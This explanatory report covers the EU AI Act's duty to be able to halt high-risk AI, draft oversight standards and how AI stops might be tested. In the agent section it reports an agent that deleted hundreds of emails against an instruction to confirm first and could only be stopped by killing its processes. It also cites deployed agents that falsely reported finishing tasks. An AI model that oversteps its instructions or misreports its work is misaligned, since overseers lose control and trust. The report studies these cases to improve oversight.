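The AI stop duty gives overseers a means of halting the system but does not oblige them to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sometimes obliges the deployer to act. It requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and to suspend its use of the system. "Risk" here is a term from general EU product law that means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The threshold is still fairly low, because the deployer needs only a reason for concern, not proof.

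A separate rule requires the deployer to report serious incidents immediately. It does not repeat the duty to suspend use, but an incident will usually give the deployer enough reason for concern to trigger that duty.

Suspending use is an organisational step and may not involve a stop button. A bank can suspend a credit-scoring system by sending it no more applications. An AI system that directly controls something, such as a city's water supply, is harder to suspend, because the utility needs a tested way to halt the system and run the supply without it. If the provider has neglected the stop function, the deployer may be unable to carry out its own duty safely.

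Article 20 puts a similar duty on providers, who must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if they have reason to consider that it breaches the Act.

The Act requires an immediate stop in one case. Police generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority to use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect. In some cases they may request it up to 48 hours after starting. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system for that search "with immediate effect" and delete the related personal data. This duty protects the suspect's rights and applies even if the system has no technical fault.

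### Which AI systems the duty covers

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use.

The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a toy, lift or medical device, or is a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would not normally count as a safety component, but a system that checks whether someone is standing between the doors would.

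Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every AI requirement, including the stop duty. Common specifications are technical rules the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. This gives manufacturers the same incentive to follow standards as Annex IV of the Machinery Directive does.

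The second route, in Article 6(2), depends on how the system is used. Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. If a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, the provider can conclude that the high-risk rules do not apply. The provider must register the system and document its assessment, and an authority can ask to see it. In effect, the provider is the first to decide whether its system needs a stop.

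Article 14 does not apply to ordinary chatbots and programming assistants unless their intended purpose is high-risk. It also does not apply to AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems still under research or development that are not yet on the market or in service. AI safety components in cars and aircraft instead come under the laws on those products, which are meant to incorporate corresponding requirements later.

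### General-purpose models

The AI stop duty does not apply to a general-purpose AI model itself, such as the language model behind a chatbot, which can perform many tasks and be built into other firms' products. If a software firm builds a high-risk recruitment system on another company's model, the software firm is the provider of that system and must enable the deployer to halt it.

It can usually do so without halting the model, since it only has to stop the recruitment system from sending requests to the model. The software firm and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from this rule, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

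The model's developer has its own duties under the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Neither article mentions the ability to halt a model.

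The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, treats loss of control as a systemic risk that signatories must assess. The definition includes people losing the ability to shut down a model reliably. Signatories commit to going ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request the same measures under Article 93 of the AI Act.

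Withdrawing a model ends its supply but does not necessarily halt it, since copies that other people have downloaded can keep running. The Code therefore contains no express duty to be able to halt a model. It may lead to one indirectly, because a developer could hardly claim to have dealt with the risk of losing control of a model if it had no reliable way to shut it down.

The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Developers can use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, but the European Union notes in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity.

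### Which law governs AI in machinery

Under the original AI Act, Article 14 would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery, alongside machinery law. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act by moving machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which covers products that the Act mostly leaves to their own laws. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, describes the result as a sector-specific approach that takes machinery out of the AI Act's technical obligations.

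The Commission will probably bring back the AI stop duty through machinery law. It must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 14. The requirements must provide a consistent level of protection but need not copy the Act's wording, so the Commission could write a more precise stop duty for machines. The European Parliament and the Council can each block the Commission's text.

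The new requirements must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 26, which contains the duty to suspend use, is not on the list, so the new requirements will not impose that duty on an employer whose machine contains high-risk AI. The employer will still have duties under workplace safety law.

Two stop duties in the same annex could then apply to one machine. For example, a press might have a camera system that uses machine learning to detect hands and stop the press. The emergency stop halts the press. Halting the camera system while the press keeps running removes a safeguard and makes the machine more dangerous. The camera system can halt in a safe state only if the press has stopped too.

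Machinery law already points to this solution. If a component of a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. Machinery law also covers some of the oversight that Article 14 requires. For instance, a machine whose behaviour evolves must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

The amendment also lets standards and common specifications under the AI Act give machines the presumption of conformity, until the Commission cites standards or adopts common specifications on high-risk AI under the machinery Regulation. The oversight standard that JTC 21 is drafting could therefore affect machinery before the machinery committees write their own.

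### When the duties apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. The European Union postponed both dates in the Digital Omnibus, partly because standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now schedules the last main milestone for 2 August 2028.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
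| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for systems that are high-risk because of the product, and the latest date for the new AI requirements in machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

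Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model once a single unit is on the market by that date. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can still be selling that system unchanged in 2035 without having added a stop.

The 1989 employers' Directive was stricter because it set a deadline for upgrading old machines. The AI Act sets no such deadline for private deployers. But software rarely stays unchanged for long, so whether the Act comes to cover an older system depends largely on how large an update must be before authorities call it significant.

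## What do the draft European AI standards say about stopping?

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't specify how fast a system must halt, whether it may restart by itself or what counts as a safe state. prEN 18229-3, "Human oversight", which JTC 21 released for public comment in the summer of 2026, should fill these gaps. It is AI's closest equivalent to ISO 13850. But it is still a draft ("pr" marks a proposed European standard), so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

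The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, is free, while the full text costs at least €105.20. The headings show which subjects the draft covers and roughly how much space each takes, but not what any clause requires.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. An early version of that request (M/593), the *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022), lists human oversight among the areas the proposed law covered. In June 2025, the Commission replaced M/593 with a second request, M/613, which sets a later deadline and follows the final text of the Act. The scope and technical content of the standards should stay the same, according to the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025).

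Human oversight is the fifth of ten subjects in M/613, and the section on it is two sentences long. CEN and CENELEC must write human oversight specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. The AI stop duty is one of those elements, but the Commission adds no specifics about it, such as a response time, a definition of "safe state" or a rule on whether a stop command takes priority over other instructions.

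Another passage in the same annex says there will be specific requirements on "vertical specifications" for oversight, meaning rules for particular sectors or uses, but the oversight section contains none. The accuracy section does include a request for measures suited to certain systems, so perhaps the drafters cut the oversight text and forgot to remove the cross-reference. Either way, JTC 21 has more to decide than the committee that wrote ISO 13850, which could build on a law that already required a latching device.

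The request's general rules are more useful for drafting a clause on stopping. Specifications may be based on a technology, a process or a methodology, as long as they are detailed enough to ensure compliance. Where applicable, they must include test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". The Commission accepts that a standard cannot always consider every use of AI, but the standard must at least cover a range of technical solutions for manufacturers to choose from, possibly with guidance on how to choose.

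The standards must also take into account the state of the art, which the Commission defines as mature capability that practitioners accept as good practice. It need not include experimental research. This definition suits a committee that can codify existing devices, as the emergency stop committees did, but it helps JTC 21 only if AI providers already have accepted ways of stopping their systems.

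The AI Act doesn't define "safe state", so JTC 21 is free to define it. The Commission forbids only definitions that contradict the Act's intent or objectives, and it wants all the AI standards to use the same terms.

Finally, the Commission wants each standard to stand largely on its own. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot count as covering a legal requirement, and drafters should avoid "normative reference chains", in which one standard refers to a second and the second to a third. Emergency stops depend on such a chain, in which the standard for the stop function refers to one for the button, which refers to one for the contacts inside it. JTC 21 would struggle to copy that arrangement even if component standards for stopping software existed.

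### How oversight got its own standard

The original project began at DIN in April 2024. It was meant to produce a broad framework for trustworthy AI, with shared terms, "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular fields. National experts received a working draft on 12 November 2024 and had four weeks to comment, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), a notice by one of the contributors.

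By early 2026 the framework had two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, while Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the working group reviewed the remaining requests for changes to Part 1 on 7 and 9 January, then sent the text to the Commission before the public enquiry.

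JTC 21 then split up Part 1. In March 2026 the Serbian standards body, ISS, registered a new Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight" (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The project that DIN began on 29 May covers only human oversight. As of July, Part 1 covered logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight, according to Luxembourg's official overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

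The split let the parts move at different speeds. The logging part went to enquiry on 28 May, two months before the British edition of the oversight draft appeared. The split also made older references misleading, because the number prEN 18229-1 now refers to the part on logging. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers recommendations for the period before harmonised standards exist and names prEN 18229-1 as the relevant draft. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article by a German electrical engineering association, does the same.

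Splitting the combined draft does not seem to have changed the outline much. VDE expected that draft to cover five oversight topics: links with risk management, technical implementation, measures for the deployer, remote biometric identification and the instructions for use. All five are recognisable in the headings of Part 3.

The British edition, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July 2026. DIN published the German edition on 7 August and set 7 October as the end of its public enquiry. BSI's comment page gives the number of comments, four, but not their text. JTC 21 must now deal with all the national bodies' comments, and the Commission must assess the finished standard before citing it.

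The text may change a lot in the process. JTC 21's draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed its enquiry vote in January 2026, according to ETUC. By July, Portail Qualité listed the standard as published.

### What the headings show

The table matches the provisions of Article 14 with the headings in the draft that seem closest. The official mapping is in the draft's Annex ZA.

| Article 14 of the AI Act | Closest headings in prEN 18229-3 | Pages |
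|---|---|---|
| Oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context | 5.2 Risk-management integration, 5.3 Human Oversight measure categories | 13–19 |
| Measures left to the deployer | 5.4 Specification of deployer-implemented oversight measures | 19–21 |
| Awareness of automation bias | 5.5 Automation bias and human factors | 21 |
| Correct interpretation of the output | 5.6 Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools | 21–22 |
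| Disregard, override or reverse the output | 5.7.2 Disregard, 5.7.3 Override, 5.7.4 Reverse | 22–23 |
| Intervene or interrupt, so that the system halts in a safe state | 5.7.5 Safe state transition | 23–24 |
| Two people confirm a biometric match | 5.8 RBI systems (remote biometric identification) | 24–26 |

Clause 5.7.5, on safe state transition, appears to be the counterpart of the AI stop duty. It takes up about a page at most, since it starts on page 23 and the next clause starts on page 24. The machinery requirement on emergency stops is also short, so the clause's length need not be a weakness.

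No heading contains the words "stop", "halt" or "interrupt". The title of 5.7.5 refers instead to a transition to a safe state, which in ordinary engineering language could mean a complete shutdown or a switch to manual control. The heading therefore does not settle whether every high-risk system needs a way to halt, which Article 14 leaves in some doubt.

If the words have their everyday meaning, the four intervention functions might differ as follows in a bank's credit-scoring system. An employee disregards a score by deciding without it, overrides a refusal by approving the loan, and reverses a decision by undoing it after it has taken effect. These three actions deal with single decisions. If the system is wrongly rejecting hundreds of applicants an hour, the employee needs the fourth function, a safe state transition, which acts on the system itself.

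According to the title of clause 5.7, all four functions are for a "designated person", so the draft follows Article 14 and reserves the halt for assigned overseers.

The draft has a clause called "Reaction timeframe" (5.2.2), which could set a fixed time limit or have each provider work one out from the system's risks. A fixed limit would be hard to choose for a standard that covers both recruitment software and gas networks. A limit chosen by the provider would fit more systems, but an authority would then have to check the provider's reasoning.

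Clause 5.2.4 of the AI draft covers the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". For example, a system that balances an electricity grid may act within milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene. ISO 13850, by contrast, excludes machines on which a stop would not help. How well the AI clause protects people depends largely on what it requires in place of a human stop. An automatic limit on what the system may do would protect them better than a document explaining why nobody could intervene.

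The next clause, 5.2.5, is titled "Overload and conflict". The title could refer to overseers who receive more alerts than they can handle, to contradictory orders from different people, or to both.

Clause 5.3 sorts oversight measures by when people get involved: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. That timing affects what a stop can prevent. Someone who reviews last month's benefit decisions can halt the system only in time to prevent further mistakes. Someone who monitors a gas network continuously may be able to prevent the first accident.

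Article 14 of the AI Act appears to let a provider leave even the stop function for the deployer to implement. The draft standard has a clause on "conditions" for deployer-implemented measures (5.4.1) and another on "limitations on residual risk" (5.4.2). If these clauses are strict, a provider may have to build in a stop whenever it is feasible, but they will change little if they only concern documentation.

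### How the draft compares with ISO 13850

A missing heading is weak evidence that a requirement is missing, because a single sentence under "General" in clause 5.7.1 could set a maximum stopping time. The table therefore separates what the headings and published scope establish from what depends on the text of the clauses.

| Point | ISO 13850:2015 | What is established about prEN 18229-3 | What depends on the clause text |
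|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One safeguard, the emergency stop function | Human oversight as a whole, including four intervention functions | Whether a safe state transition always means a halt |
| Scope | Machinery, except hand-held machines and those on which a stop would not reduce the risk | AI systems in any sector, mainly for organisations that place them on the market or put them into service | Whether some systems need no stop |
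| Prescribed device | A red latching control, with any background yellow | No heading names a button or other device | Whether a clause requires a particular control or screen layout |
| Performance level | At least level c, or SIL 1 | No heading names a reliability level | Whether the text sets one, or gives a reaction time in figures |
| Test method | Tests of the button are in a component standard, IEC 60947-5-5 | One heading on testing for automation bias, none on testing an intervention function | Whether clause 5.7 contains tests or pass criteria |
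| Component standards | IEC 60947-5-5, on emergency stop devices | A clause on normative references exists | Whether it lists any component standards |

Only a few things are certainly missing from the draft. It has no legal effect yet, is not specific to any sector, and has no separate clause for a stop device, reliability levels or tests of the stop.

The lack of sector-specific standards may matter more than the missing device. ISO 13850 is also general, but hundreds of machine-specific standards can adapt its rules to a press or a packaging line. Portail Qualité's list of JTC 21's major projects includes no sector-specific oversight standard. The closest item is a planned technical report on risk management in critical digital infrastructure, but technical reports don't set requirements. For now, a provider of medical triage software would have to work out for itself how to apply the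 general clauses.

The draft AI standard also has to cover more law than EN ISO 13850, which covers a single requirement. The Commission wants the standards on human oversight to cover everything in Article 14, so the committee must divide its time between the stop function, automation bias, the interpretation of outputs and biometric identification. In the draft, biometric identification takes up about as many pages as all four intervention functions together.

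The clause text of Part 1, on logging, from the same working group, is available to read. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of that part, cites three other standards as normative references, on quality management, logging and risk management. None of them is a component standard like IEC 60947-5-5. Part 3 has a different subject and may refer to other documents.

The logging draft also defines harm, which includes injury and interference with fundamental rights, even if the person concerned is unaware of the interference. The definition comes from prEN 18228, the draft on risk management, and the Commission wants common terms, so Part 3 will probably use it too. If it does, halting a system could itself cause harm as Part 3 defines it. For example, if a benefits office halts its software and has no staff to take over, claimants may go without money they are entitled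 to.

### International standards on control and oversight

ISO 13850 entered EU law easily because CEN adopted the international text unchanged. For AI, the Commission allows harmonised standards to use ISO or IEC texts only if the texts are compatible with the AI Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with the EU's values. An international standard that leaves out fundamental rights would have trouble meeting this condition.

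Two international documents come closest to addressing stopping. ISO/IEC TS 8200 is a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems. ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, builds on it. It covers human control and monitoring throughout an AI system's life, for organisations of every type.

ISO/IEC 42105 reached the committee draft stage in December 2024. The German enquiry on the next version, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), ended on 16 February 2026. Portail Qualité still listed the document as under development in July.

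Neither document gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42105 is also guidance. A provider can still cite either one in its technical documentation to help justify a stop function, but it must itself show that the result meets Article 14.

JTC 21's other projects show how an international text can gain legal effect in the EU or fail to. For logging, the European and international committees developed ISO/IEC 24970 in parallel, and the European draft cites it as a normative reference, so complying with the European standard may require following parts of the international one. CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, to an enquiry for adoption as a European standard. But ETUC notes that they do not intend it to be harmonised under the AI Act, because JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for that purpose. A European edition of ISO/IEC 42105 could likewise have no special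 legal effect.

Functional safety, the field that machinery's performance levels come from, is another possible source of rules. The international committee on AI is preparing a series of technical specifications on functional safety and AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A measure of how reliably a stop works would fit that subject, but it is not clear from the title whether the series includes one.

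### Should the standard prescribe a design?

A prescriptive standard specifies features of the product, such as a red button. A process-based standard specifies the steps a provider must take, such as identifying risks and choosing measures against them. A performance-based standard sets a measurable result and lets the provider choose how to achieve it. The Commission describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based" in the preamble to M/613, though the annex also allows technology-based and process-based specifications.

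Suppose JTC 21 wrote a software equivalent of the red button. Every high-risk system would need a stop command on the overseer's main screen that halted the system within two seconds and prevented a restart until someone released the stop. This could suit an AI agent that is sending wrong payments. In a gas network, however, halting the control system that quickly might be more dangerous than letting it finish closing a valve. A recruitment tool that runs overnight wouldn't need to stop so fast, and its overseer may not be awake to use the command.

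This variety is the best reason for a process-based standard. Such a standard lets each provider choose a stop that fits its system, and the committee doesn't have to rewrite it whenever the technology changes. The Commission also argues that technology-neutral standards put competitors on an equal footing, which it considers particularly important for small and medium-sized firms.

Prescriptive rules for oversight could also multiply indefinitely. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that a checklist might need to cover the overseer's skills and even the maximum time they may spend on an oversight task. A checklist could make compliance straightforward, the paper says, but may do little to reduce the risks the AI Act is meant to address. An overseer might have a stop command, the right training certificate and short shifts, and still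 not notice when something goes wrong.

One argument for prescribing the stop's design is that it helps the people who have to use it. A worker recognises an emergency stop on an unfamiliar machine because standards committees fixed its colours. If every AI provider designs its own stop command, an overseer who changes jobs has to learn where the new one is, perhaps during an incident.

A fixed design also helps inspectors, who can check within minutes whether a stop command exists and whether the system stays halted. But to judge whether a provider chose a sensible reaction time, they need to understand the system and its risks. A small provider may also prefer a fixed design to an open-ended risk assessment, although the Commission thinks neutral standards help small firms.

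Process rules have a further weakness when following them gives a presumption of conformity. A provider could follow every step, record its reasoning and still build a poor stop function. The authority would then have to show that the product breaches Article 14, which has little precise wording to rely on. Bisconti and Galisai's warning about vague mappings between standards and law applies here, because a clause that any documented decision can satisfy gives neither the provider nor the authority much certainty.

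ISO 13850 combines the two approaches. It prescribes the parts that are much the same on every machine, such as the colour and the manual reset, and leaves the choice of whether to cut power immediately or brake first to the risk assessment. An AI standard could likewise require that every halted system stay halted until someone deliberately restarts it, and that no other instruction override the halt. The provider would then determine the safe state and how quickly the system must reach it.

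The logging draft already combines the two approaches. The provider decides how much traceability its system needs, then answers set questions about the hazardous situations it has identified. If any of those situations could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. A clause on stopping could use the same method. For example, it could require a built-in stop with a tested halting time for any system that could cause irreversible harm before the deployer could disconnect it.

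## Can a safe stop for AI be specified and tested as a machine's can?

A clause can easily require a tested halting time, but it is harder to decide what state the system should be in after it halts and to give laboratories a way to check that state. Five conditions helped with machinery: people agreed on the hazard, engineers knew the safe state, laboratories could repeat the tests, one cheap button fitted thousands of machine designs, and the committees had existing practice to write down. These conditions hold to different degrees for an insulin pump, a system that awards public aid and a software agent that uses outside tools.

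### What the Spanish guide recommends

The pump and the aid system are the two worked examples in the oversight guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. AESIA reads the AI stop duty as requiring a mechanism to deactivate the system, a procedure for doing so, or both. Its recommendations on interruption are part of its advice on how much autonomy to give a system. A "human in the loop" approves each action before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" can reverse actions the system has taken by itself. AESIA usually recommends approval in advance for high-risk systems, because harm to people's rights can be hard to reverse.

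Both arrangements need a mechanism to deactivate the system immediately and a business continuity plan to restore the work it supported. The provider should describe the stop mechanism or procedure in its manuals.

For the insulin pump, AESIA recommends that a doctor validate or adjust each dose before the patient loads it into the pump and injects it. For the aid system, it recommends that an official review each family's application and validate the amount the system proposes. Neither system can do much without a person's approval, so an emergency halt is rarely necessary. But AESIA does not describe a safe state for either system, set a halting time more exact than "immediate", or suggest a test of the stop.

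The nearest thing to a test is a "forced error" mode, in which the system is made to produce wrong outputs. It might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, or an amount of aid that does not match a family's income. The deployer then checks whether the doctor or official notices. AESIA limits this mode to test environments, since a planted error in a live system could lead to a real mistake. The exercise is meant to reveal whether people trust the system too much, but a deployer could extend it by asking them to halt the system and timing how long that takes.

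### The insulin pump

Too much insulin is dangerous, and so is too little, so a pump that switches off is safe only for a while. In a better safe state, the software would propose no new doses and the patient would continue on a plan set in advance. The manufacturer can build this fallback, but a doctor has to choose the doses for each patient.

In AESIA's example, the stop only has to come before the patient injects. A pump that injected insulin automatically would need a faster stop. Suppose it delivers 6 units of insulin over 4 minutes, or 0.025 units per second. A stop that takes 10 seconds lets through another 0.25 units, while one that takes 2 minutes lets through 3 units, half the dose. If doctors can agree on how much extra insulin is tolerable, engineers can calculate the maximum stopping time.

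Stopping the pump cannot remove insulin already in the body. The patient may be able to compensate by eating sugar, so the stop should also trigger an alarm that shows how much insulin the pump has delivered.

A laboratory could test this stop by running the pump into a measuring vessel, halting it at different points during a dose, and checking how much more fluid comes out and whether the fallback starts. A second laboratory should get nearly the same result. The test would not show whether the software calculates good doses, just as testing an emergency stop button does not show whether the machine works well.

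### The public aid system

Halting the aid system could leave families without money. Suppose an office receives 400 applications a day and can process them all with the system's proposals, but only 120 without them. After ten working days without the system, 2,800 families would be waiting. Off is therefore a safe state only if the office can manage without the system for as long as the fault might last.

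The provider cannot guarantee this, because it does not control the office's staffing or its legal deadlines. The public authority has to define the safe state, perhaps by deciding which families its staff should help first.

Speed is less important here because, as AESIA points out, the system only makes proposals, and these don't need an immediate decision. Stopping it in two seconds would be little better than stopping it in ten minutes, as long as no decision based on a faulty proposal goes out afterwards.

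AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the official decided, which would help the office find and reopen the affected cases. The office can pay a wrongly refused family what it is owed, but that does not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. A family that received too much may have spent the money, so reclaiming it could do new harm.

The best test would be a drill in which the office works for a day without the system. Managers could count the applications that staff process by hand and time the search for every decision made since a given date. Another office with the same software might do much better or worse, so a laboratory could certify that the software halts, but not that a particular office is in a safe state afterwards.

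### An agent halted partway through a task

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", the computer it was running on. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by then.

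The AI stop duty would not normally apply to a personal email assistant. But Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk. Such an agent might screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and write rejection emails.

Suppose a recruitment agent also sends those emails, one every 4 seconds, and a fault makes it reject everyone. If the overseer takes 3 minutes to notice, 45 people will have received a rejection by then. A stop that takes 2 seconds allows at most one more email, and a stop that takes a minute allows 15. Noticing the fault sooner would therefore prevent more rejections than stopping the agent faster.

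Killing an AI agent's program at once resembles a category 0 stop, which cuts a machine's power immediately, but it may not leave a safe state. The agent might have sent an email without recording it, and could send it again after a restart. A procedure closer to category 1 would let the agent finish and record its current step before cutting off its access to email and other tools. Cutting off that access would also stop helper agents and scheduled jobs that might outlive the main program, if they rely on it.

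*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets the goal that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point. The agent should be unable to tamper with the means of doing this. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. This may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, so a company that Article 14 does not mention might have to help define the safe state.

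Software engineers call a return to an earlier state a rollback. For AI agents, this means restoring a saved checkpoint and compensating for actions that have already taken effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) ranks rollback as the intervention that requires the most from the supporting software.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can undo them. Their definitions would apply to the recruitment agent roughly as follows:

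| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a CV |
| Restorable | The agent or its user can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private ranking, if a saved copy exists |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Booking an interview room and then cancelling it |
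| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a recruiter's access to the applicant files |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the consequence | Sending a rejection email |

The catalogue labels 115 of its 536 tools irreversible, which is more than half of the 203 that can change anything. These labels are drafts, and when one author reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched them. Most of his other ratings put the tool in a less reversible class, so the catalogue may understate how hard the tools' actions are to undo.

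Even when an agent's action can be reversed, reversing it can do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that a person had edited after the agent did, they erased that person's work every time. Merging the versions preserved the work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If both edits were on the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict unresolved.

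To test an AI agent's stop, a tester could connect the agent to a dummy mail server and calendar, then halt it before, during and after each step of a task. Repeating each halt five times would take 300 runs for a 20-step task. The tester would check that no further requests reach the dummy systems, that nothing restarts, and that the log lists every completed action. The agent's own account would not be enough, because Nannini and colleagues cite deployed agents that reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise.

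### How the conditions apply

| Condition that helped in machinery | Insulin pump | Public aid system | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the hazard | Strong | Weaker, because people disagree about what a fair award is | Clear for a mass rejection, less so for a biased ranking |
| Known safe state | Yes, once a doctor sets a fallback for the patient | Only if the office can manage without the system | Depends on which step the agent has reached |
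| Repeatable test | Yes, on a test bench | For the software, but not for the office | For the halt, but less so for the agent's behaviour |
| Cheap common component | Plausible within one family of pumps | Little beyond an off switch | Plausible, as a switch that cuts off access to tools |
| Existing practice | Medical device engineering | Manual casework and continuity planning | Young, but partly based on older database methods |

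The pump is the most like an ordinary machine. The aid system is technically the simplest to halt, but its safe state depends on an organisation. A common switch may be possible for the agent, but the state after a stop would change from moment to moment.

### The case that standards can do it

Machinery has no single safe state either, as the magnetic chuck shows, and ISO 13850 left such cases to the risk assessment or other standards. An AI standard could define a safe state as one in which the system takes no further outside action and stays halted, any necessary fallback is running, and the overseer can see what the system has already done.

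Sector standards could then set the thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, but it can define the test methods and leave "hooks" for sector-specific targets. For stopping, the general standard might require every provider to declare a maximum halting time and test it at random points in the system's work. The standard for insulin pumps would limit the insulin delivered after a stop. A standard for public aid might set the number of days an office must be able to work by hand, and one for recruitment agents might limit the number of messages sent after a stop.

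Many AI models can behave differently each time they run, but Bisconti and Galisai argue that tests of them can still be reproducible. In their account, outputs can differ as long as a measured property stays stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results differ. Two laboratories might see the recruitment agent write different emails and still agree that its access ended within 2 seconds.

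If a stop works in all 300 test runs, and those runs are independent and representative of real use, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Testers can often run that many tests on software overnight, but stopping a heavy press 3,000 times would be much less practical.

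The most important point in favour is that the stop does not have to depend on the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out. That program can check for a stop command before each step and halt if it finds one, whatever the model produces. Engineers can test this check much as they test other software. The argument fits Yue's experience, in which her instruction to confirm before acting failed but ending the processes worked.

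A standards committee would also have some existing practice to codify. Casper and colleagues found that several governments and companies want the controls outside the agent's reach. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on a separate control system, and a Chinese framework requires "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework describes a "containment ladder" that starts with slowing the agent's use of tools and ends with a permanent shutdown. The idea of compensating for completed steps is older. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces its classification of agents' actions to database research published in 1987.

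Logs could make AI stops easier to monitor than mechanical ones, since an ordinary emergency stop button keeps no log. Bisconti and Galisai want tamper-resistant logs, timed by synchronised clocks, that include each tool the system uses and the result. An authority could use these to calculate how long real halts took and compare the times with the provider's tests.

### The case against

An engineer can measure how long a system takes to halt, but that measurement alone cannot establish how long is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) make this argument about the AI Act's accuracy requirement in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* They argue that any threshold involves a judgement about which errors and risks people should bear. They expect harmonised standards on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave these judgements to providers and, ultimately, the authorities,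 because standards committees usually avoid such questions.

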